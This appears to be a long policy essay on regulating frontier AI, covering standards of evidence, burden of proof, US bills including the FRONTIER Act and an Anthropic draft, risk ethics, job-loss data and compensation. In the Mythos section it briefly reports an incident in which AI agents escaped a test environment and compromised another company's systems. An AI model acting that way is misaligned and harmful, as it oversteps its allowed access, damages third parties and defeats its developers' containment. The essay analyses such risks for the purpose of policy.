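Frontier AI makes the dilemma harder because models improve faster than legislatures can pass laws. Suppose a danger can be demonstrated only one year before it can cause a catastrophe, and Congress needs three years to pass a law. If Congress waits for proof before it starts, the public is exposed to the danger for two years without the law. To avoid that gap, Congress would have to start writing the law based on a forecast.

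### What counts as evidence

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended transparency, outside risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The report counted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that had already happened, because people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Anthropic welcomed the draft and called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build evidence about a new technology.

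In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because the companies that a rule would restrict also control much of the research and access to models. Evidence accumulates fastest about harms that are familiar and easy to measure, so a legislature that waits for it will neglect unprecedented ones. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors still want policy to rest on evidence, but they think the first laws should produce it, and they list 15 goals for such laws.

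Experts can also move between advising government and working in industry. Anthropic has announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer, although the California report came out first.

Because companies control the evidence, a lack of it is reassuring only if the law makes them look for dangers and report them. In an invented example, a legislator thinks it as likely as not that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company will find out, but the public hears of only one such finding in five. After a year with no public finding, the legislator should still put the chance of danger at 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. If a disclosure law made nine findings in ten public, the chance after the same year would be 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent.

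Another way to handle disagreement about evidence is to agree in advance on what findings would require action. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes how a company or government can commit to particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular ability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to secure the model's weights and block such requests. Someone who doubts that models will ever have the ability can still accept the commitment, because it requires little unless a model turns out to have it.

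The method works only if tests can show whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic's tests for biological dangers often could not. It also fails if the company can rewrite the commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's view of the evidence has changed a good deal since 2024. The LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a letter from that year in which Anthropic asked California to drop "pre-harm enforcement" from SB 1047 and focus the bill on companies that caused actual catastrophes, which it described as "still hypothetical". In 2025, Anthropic backed transparency laws in California and New York.

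Amodei gave the reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei wrote that when the company fixed a list of requirements for future models in its own safety policy, 95 per cent of the compliance effort was likely to go to requirements that mattered very little, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could revise its policy, but a statute would have been much harder to change.

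By June, Amodei thought that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release, subject to protections against political favouritism. By the same principle, he thought that controls like those on nuclear materials might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that lawmakers should not impose them yet.

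In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (January 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier drew a different lesson from an earlier essay by Amodei, citing it in support of waiting for evidence. He criticised bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind people, sometimes hourly, that they were using AI, because nobody knew whether the reminders would work and users might learn to ignore them. He wanted laws to include data gathering and sunset clauses, and he wanted intervention reserved for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Frazier did not specify what would count as proof. Anthropic had not published a test in 2025 for when transparency would stop being enough, so it is hard to judge whether new evidence or a change in the political climate did more to change its position.

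There were also commercial reasons for doubt. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the essay was sure to prompt accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court. These motives make evidence from outside Anthropic more valuable, though they do not make Amodei wrong.

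### Mythos and the Hugging Face incident

Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. He wrote that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) was more mixed. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding such flaws.

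According to LawAI, Representative Trahan wrote that Mythos's abilities had motivated her to support the bill she was negotiating with Representative Obernolte.

However, Mythos is direct evidence for only one of the four areas in Amodei's proposal, cybersecurity. His statements that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind are forecasts. A strict reading of the principle would have justified binding rules on hacking ability in June and continued disclosure for the other areas. Amodei could reply that when a model exceeds the trend in one field, we should expect surprises in others, and that testing gathers evidence. The second reply supports the tests more strongly than the power to block a release.

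The Mythos case is also weak evidence on whether companies need supervision. Anthropic found a danger and held the model back without any law requiring it to, so a defender of self-governance could count the case as a success. By contrast, in the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems, which showed that a leading developer could fail to contain its own models. One escape isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen. But together the two cases support the argument for binding rules, at least for hacking and loss of control, that the ability is real and that a company's own precautions may not contain it.

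### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is mixed, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Since 1938, for example, American law has required companies to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe before selling it. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, nobody had yet shown that it harmed babies in the womb, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval because the safety data were inadequate. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, but very few in the United States. If the agency had needed to prove danger, the drug could have been on sale for about a year before the proof existed.

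Requiring proof of safety is slow, though. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work. A frontier AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended. Amodei cites the regulation of drugs and aircraft as an example for AI to follow, but in the same essay he asks drug regulators to be less sceptical.

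The standard of proof should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose blocking a harmless model causes society a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 50. If the chance that a model is dangerous is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from blocking it and 50*p* from releasing it. Blocking is better whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A court that blocked only models that were more likely than not to be dangerous would allow the release of one with a 40 per cent chance of causing the larger loss.

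A statute can reduce this problem by requiring proof of the risk itself. The government might then have to show that a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe probably exists, but not that a catastrophe is probable. Judges would still need to know how large a chance is enough.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The two most detailed federal texts of 2026 both require the government to meet a burden of proof before it can stop a model, but one sets a much heavier burden.

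The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after preliminarily determining that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

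Anthropic's alternative became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, and no other federal body could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

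| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Role of the court | Overturns a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators |
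| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Updating the rules | Officials set minimum requirements and review them yearly | Officials cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides those too, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

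Suppose Anthropic had decided in April to release Mythos to everyone. Because Epoch AI's evidence was mixed, a rule requiring the developer to prove safety would probably have kept the model restricted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have stopped the release immediately and assembled the case over the following weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

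The FRONTIER Act would also impose extra requirements on the largest developers before any emergency. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

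### The critics and the company's answer

Critics thought the draft might leave the public worse protected than it already was. The journalist Shakeel Hashim collected the main objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not how failing to block it might hurt anyone. Because the draft overrode state laws and gave officials no power to set standards, Congress would have had to pass another statute each time the rules went out of date.

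The draft also differed from what Anthropic had proposed in June. Amodei had written that regulators should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests a developer would have to meet a standard, as an aircraft maker does. Anthropic had also said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal (Quartz, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be guarded against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, as they do to urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. The damage thresholds came from California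 law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December, Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said he had not read the text, which went beyond what the team was supposed to write, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thinks the export control order on Mythos and Fable showed that it already can, but that it acted in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with American allies.

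That order supports both sides, because it shows that an administration can restrict a model abruptly, as Anthropic fears, and that a formal procedure with reasons, deadlines and a hearing would be an improvement. The FRONTIER Act provides such a procedure, although the secretary would choose the hearing officer and a developer would generally have to wait for a final order before going to court. American workplace safety law offers a compromise. It lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, but the order lasts at most five days. Under a similar rule for AI, the secretary could stop a release immediately but would have to justify the decision to a judge within a few days. The judge would weigh both the harm from releasing the model and the harm from blocking it.

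### Laws written after an incident

Waiting for evidence often means waiting for an accident, and legislators may then write a bad law. Anthropic made the same point when it endorsed SB 53, writing that governance would develop either "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". After an accident, legislators act in a hurry, concentrate on what has just happened and compete to look tough. Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its broad surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. After the AI incidents of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years, as TechSpot noted. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning also jolted some lawmakers. The warning, however, described what AI developers believed and contained no new measurement of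 the danger.

But laws that follow disasters are not always bad. The drug law that kept thalidomide off the American market passed in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Congress had already been debating versions of the bill since 1933, and the deaths brought enough votes to pass it.

A legislature can go further and enact the response before the accident, as an if-then rule. For example, if an AI agent breaks into an outside system without authorisation, a statute might require its developer to cut that model's network access for 30 days while an independent investigator finds the cause. The developer could then restore access unless the regulator objected. The Hugging Face incident would have triggered that rule, and nobody would have needed to argue during the crisis about whether it was serious enough to act on. Because a fixed trigger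 will sometimes catch trivial events, the automatic response should be temporary and fairly mild.

Developers would have a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding them would have to exceed the cost of the suspension. The law would also need to define incidents broadly. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California law generally counts a loss of control as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

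Triggers agreed in advance cover only the accidents that someone foresaw. The royal commission on the motor car, for example, would have written a trigger about dust. A government needs a general emergency power for everything else. The FRONTIER Act's version applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models turn out to be dangerous.

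## Distribution of gains, losses and risk

Evidence about the size of a danger does not show who bears it. A release whose total benefits exceed its total costs can still enrich shareholders and subscribers while endangering people who gain almost nothing. Complaints about this often combine four separate claims:

- People exposed to a risk should share in its benefits or have agreed to it.
- Large losses of work or income justify public rules.
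- The law must stop a few companies from gaining too much power.
- Rules have costs too, and these fall harder on some developers than on others.

These arguments all appeal to fairness, but they call for different laws. A tax can fund payments to replace lost wages, but it does little to limit a company's power. Strict licensing that restrains the largest developers may ruin the small ones.

### Imposing risk on other people

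The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asks them. Häggström notes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new OpenAI model might endanger.

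Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this lets a benefit to one person cancel out a danger to another. He starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. The right can't be absolute, because drivers slightly endanger pedestrians. It also can't require each risk to benefit the person exposed to it, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrian. But people can exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another and all gain from being able to drive, and someone who lives near one factory may buy the products of another.

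Hansson would therefore allow a risk only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Without the fairness requirement, an upper class could take nearly all the gains and leave the dangerous work to others, as long as the others ended up slightly better off than they would be outside society.

In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, and each person would want $100 to accept that risk. A billion subscribers each gain $2,000 from the model, and the other seven billion people each gain $20. Counting the risk, each subscriber comes out $1,900 ahead and everyone else $80 behind. The total gain is $1.34 trillion, so the release passes the ordinary test, but it fails Hansson's because most people lose. It would pass Hansson's test if the developer cut the risk to below 1 in 500,000, because $20 would then be enough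 for each person to accept it. It would also pass if the subscribers paid everyone else $100 each, which would cost each subscriber $700 and leave them $1,200 ahead. Hansson's principle would therefore forbid the release only if the developer neither shared the benefits nor reduced the risk.

The philosopher Johann Frick has a more exact test, which Rüger (2018) explains and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. An action must be justifiable to each person separately, and a possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the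 first. Frick would choose the second, although about a thousand children will die, because it gives each child the better expected outcome. He would reject a vaccine if doctors already knew which thousand children it would fail to save.

Some AI risks can pass this test. If a model lowers a patient's chance of dying from disease by 1 in 1,000 and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe, the patient has no complaint. But someone whose hospital will never use the model does have one, because they face the added risk without the medical benefit.

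Rüger objects that the test gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who will either kill one of 26 hostages or leave the other 25 with lasting but fairly minor injuries. If everyone knows which hostage would die, Frick's view protects that person. If nobody knows, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one killed, and on Rüger's numbers the killing becomes the better prospect for every hostage. Rüger thinks this ignorance should make no difference, because the killing takes one life whether or not anyone knows whose it will be.

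A developer could exploit this weakness by choosing not to find out whom its model endangers. Frick partly answers this, because he excuses ignorance only when removing it would require spending more than anyone could justifiably be expected to spend. A company that skipped a cheap test could not use that excuse.

### Who may accept a risk for the public

A frontier company could not operate if it needed the individual consent of everyone it might hurt, and neither could a railway. Hansson points out that a right to refuse would give every resident of a town a veto over every car. Getting consent only from users does not solve the problem, because people who accept a digital platform's terms have no authority to accept burdens on behalf of others, as the philosopher Seth Lazar observes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He adds that consent counts for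 little when people have no reasonable alternative to giving it.

Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given democratically. The main argument for this comes from Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, which holds that how much danger to accept in return for faster innovation is a choice between values. Engineers may be best placed to estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide that it is worth taking. When companies decide, they choose for everyone and answer mainly to shareholders. Hadfield and Freedman propose that the government set the outcomes developers must achieve and that private experts work out how to test for them.

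People differ widely in how much risk they will accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development over a risk of human extinction below 2 per cent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström does not name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. The public could accept the risk of one release without accepting the combined risk of all 35, so somebody has to set a limit on the total. Company safety frameworks are a poor substitute for a public decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework zero for consulting the public or regulators about what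 level of risk was acceptable.

People who vote against accepting a risk have not consented to it, even if they lose the vote. Defenders of democratic authority can answer that the losing side had an equal say and can try to reverse the decision later. That answer works well for a decision about tax rates, but it is weak when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, because there may be no later election. This weakness would support requiring more than a bare majority to accept the gravest risks.

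Foreigners are a greater difficulty, because Congress has no mandate from the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population who are not American. In a May 2026 survey reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A national law could still give foreigners some protection by counting their deaths equally in its definition of a catastrophe and by letting them sue. Full authority over a worldwide risk would require an international agreement. The objection does not favour the companies, however, because they have no mandate from anyone.

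The principle of democratic authority determines who should decide. A legislature may legitimately decide to leave a matter to companies, but that is different from never reaching a decision. Congress has not voted on any of the main frontier AI bills, so developers can't plausibly treat its inaction as the public's agreement.

Karpf applies a similar argument to Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that the plan suits Anthropic and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He is especially doubtful about outside evaluators who work inside a company. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that banks have supervisors because the government requires it. He argues that evaluators on ordinary salaries would work beside engineers who earn far more, and that many would eventually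 apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

Since Karpf wrote, Amodei has proposed a federal law requiring such evaluators, which answers part of the objection. The rest of the objection applies to any company leader who announces a pace for the whole world. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI chief executives, finds that the executives present advanced AI as inevitable and their own firms as indispensable to it. Readers who accept both ideas will think there is little left for a legislature to decide.

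### What the public says it wants

American polls show strong support for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 per cent "about the right amount" and 8 per cent "too much". Even among Republicans, 53 per cent chose "too little". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), an advocacy group's poll of 2,257 likely voters, found that 12 per cent trusted AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety" and 70 per cent did not.

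The wording of poll questions matters. Public Citizen (2026), another advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needed to slow down. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and this one mentions no cost. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,741 registered voters that did include a cost, and found that they preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI.

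But the public also doubts the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) separately measured confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Democrats now doubt the government more than Republicans do, which is a change from before. CBS News found that most Americans did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. The polls are good evidence that Americans don't want to leave safety to the companies, but they don't help in choosing between a disclosure law and a licence, because pollsters have rarely asked voters about that choice.

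### Evidence on jobs

In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79 per cent were concerned about the government "not having a plan" to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Three studies published later that year suggest that any job losses from AI so far are small and fall mainly on the young.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first paper, a year earlier, put the relative decline at 13 per cent. It used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company that covers millions of workers, and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. A gap of 19 per cent would appear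 if employment in the exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89 while their peers' rose from 100 to 110, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs.

The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022. Total employment has not discernibly fallen. Hiring can drop without a large fall in employment if employers replace fewer of the people who leave. If a firm of 100 people normally loses and replaces ten a year, hiring only eight cuts recruitment by a fifth but the workforce by 2 per cent.

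Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the decline. This finding does not contradict the Stanford result, which concerns the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

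These findings justify better statistics and a plan that a government could use if the losses spread, but none of them shows a loss of work large enough to justify emergency rules.

### Compensation or restriction

If the losses do spread, a government could restrict AI to protect workers, or let it develop and compensate them through taxes and transfers. Most economists would start from an argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). Redistribution discourages people from earning, whatever method the government uses. If the income tax takes 30 per cent of a rich person's extra income and a legal rule redistributes another 1 per cent, that person keeps 69 cents of each extra dollar, the same as under a 31 per cent tax. But a legal rule chosen for its effect on incomes also distorts the activity it governs. Using the tax instead avoids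 that distortion, and the government can use the saving to make everyone better off.

Suppose an AI system would bring its owners 100 and cost workers 30, and that a fifth of any tax is lost to administration and weaker incentives. A tax of 37.5 on the owners would deliver 30 to the workers (0.8 × 37.5 = 30), leaving them as well off as before, and the owners would still gain 62.5. Banning the system would protect the workers equally well, but the owners would gain nothing. The tax is better than a ban as long as less than 70 per cent of it is lost. If the owners stood to gain only 35, they could not pay 37.5 out of that gain, and a legislature that insisted workers must not lose would have to stop the system.

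Weisbach (2024) explains that using many rules to redistribute increases the waste. Suppose one rule moves 10 from rich to poor, another moves 8 the other way, and each wastes 3. The poor gain only 2, and society loses 6.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies only to rules that give up efficiency in order to redistribute. A safety rule that prevents more harm than it costs is efficient, so they would not object to it. They also set aside claims that particular people deserve payment. Even for job losses, the argument fails in three situations.

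If nobody enacts the transfer, the workers lose 30, even though the winners could have compensated them. A legislature that gave a worker's loss more than 3⅓ times the weight of an owner's gain would then prefer the ban. Kaplow and Shavell decline to address the political obstacles to taxation. Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams argue in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics* that economists should study these obstacles as seriously as other costs, and that redistribution through other rules may be worthwhile where taxes face greater obstacles than those rules do.

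**Some losers live abroad.** If call-centre workers in the Philippines bear 20 of the 30 in losses, a domestic tax of 12.5 compensates the domestic workers but not the Filipino ones, whose own government may be unable to tax the owners.

**Money can't make up for some losses.** A transfer can't compensate people who die. It may also fail to replace the standing people get from a job, or the bargaining power they have because employers need them. People who depend on transfers also have to trust future governments to keep paying.

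These failures don't automatically support restricting frontier development. Most job losses in the near future will come from employers adopting models that already exist, and stopping the next model wouldn't prevent them. A rule on the pace of layoffs would address those losses more directly. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) consider another option, encouraging inventions that raise demand for workers. They find that such steering is more valuable where safety nets are less efficient. But once technology has reduced the value of labour beyond a critical point, steering helps less and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

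### Anthropic's economic proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that ties government action to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 per cent | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, aid for the hardest-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
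| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and a basic income or public wealth fund as possibilities |

The investment accounts would extend an existing federal scheme for children and could hold shares in AI companies, while the current accounts hold only index funds. Wage insurance would temporarily replace part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they take lower-paid jobs. Anthropic admits that the evidence for wage insurance is encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany.

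Anthropic also accepts that restriction may sometimes be necessary. If unemployment reached about 10 per cent and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. The rules would have to cover every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. This position combines the argument about competition with Korinek and Stiglitz's result, which Anthropic cites.

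Unemployment is a familiar measure but may be slow to change. The French and Stanford findings concern people who were never hired, and a young person who stays at university instead of looking for work does not count as unemployed. Anthropic would therefore also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

The plan would be hard to fund if AI shifted income from workers to owners of capital, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Suppose labour income is 60, taxed at 30 per cent, and capital income is 40, taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the economy then grows by a fifth, but labour income falls to 40 and capital income rises to 80, the government collects 12 + 12 = 24, the same as before, while more people need support. Anthropic lists possible remedies, including a higher capital gains tax and a levy on AI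 use, but does not yet recommend any of them for the worst case. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also plan for different scenarios because they consider the size and timing of the economic changes highly uncertain.

The company has promised $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme, according to the summary it released with Amodei's June essay. It also says it is willing to pay its "fair share", but doesn't name an amount. A legislature would have to set the amount, and could do so while the companies are still asking to be taxed and before unemployment rises.

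### Power and wide access

Even fully compensated workers might object to a world in which three or four companies controlled the most important technology. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, reported that the economist Joseph Stiglitz fears AI will worsen both political and economic inequality. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an extreme version, in which whoever controls powerful AI uses it to spread propaganda and suppress dissent, perhaps irreversibly. This could happen even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

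Amodei shares the worry about private power. He compares future AI companies to the East India Company, which ruled much of India as a private business, and thinks that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to go further. To limit the state, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. He would also guarantee that anyone facing government action can use AI at least as capable as the government's. But a trust that a company designs for itself is still self-governance, and the worry is that self-governance may stop working once nobody outside can resist the company.

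Existing law does not fully address the power a dominant AI developer could gain. American antitrust law punishes companies that gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, so a company that came to dominate solely by building the best model would not violate it. The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on very large platforms whether or not they have behaved badly. One test for coverage is having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI might require a dominant developer to let customers move their data and agents to a rival. But it would do little about power a developer gains by using its own models internally, because user counts do not measure that use.

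Meta's answer to concentration is to give as many people as possible access to AI. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open-weight models would spread opportunity and prevent a small number of companies from holding all the power. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a powerful assistant with a future in which a central system does all valuable work and people live "on a dole of its output". City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026) makes a related free-market case against redistribution, warning that a progressive plan for sharing the gains from AI could slow those gains.

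Wide access to AI helps people who would otherwise go without it. A village clinic is better off with a good medical model, whoever owns the model. But access protects incomes less reliably than Zuckerberg suggests. If an assistant lets each designer do the work of five, and cheaper design only doubles demand, employers need two fifths as many designers, and the other three fifths lose their work even though they have the assistant too.

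Access to AI is different from control over it. A company that runs everyone's assistant on its own servers can change the assistant's price, rules or advice. Publishing a model's weights gives users control, but it also gives criminals control, and it can't be undone. Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. The argument for diffusion is therefore strong for models that are useful but not very dangerous, and much weaker for frontier models. A government can also widen access without publishing weights. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to the companies' machines.

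### What rules cost small and open developers

A law meant to restrain powerful companies can strengthen them if smaller ones can't afford to comply. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs roughly the same lawyers, documents and audits whatever its sales. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. The set-up cost alone would be 19 to 33 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, but at most about 0.03 per cent for one with sales of €1 billion.

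Those figures are for firms starting from nothing, and for products such as recruitment software, so they can't be applied to frontier models. Privacy law gives some evidence of how such costs affect a market. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, compares websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by 15 per cent in the short run, and the market for those firms' services became 17 per cent more concentrated. Google gained share relative to its smaller rivals. The regulation applied to companies of every size, so the study is a better guide to the risks of universal rules than to those of rules for frontier developers alone.

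Compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's, and most frontier proposals avoid this problem by exempting small companies. The safety framework that Anthropic released with Amodei's June essay would cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations and its developer either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company just above that revenue threshold would pay 2 per cent of its AI revenue, and one that earned $50 billion from AI would pay 0.02 per cent. If all the duties began at the threshold, they could still discourage a company from growing past it, so a legislature might phase them in.

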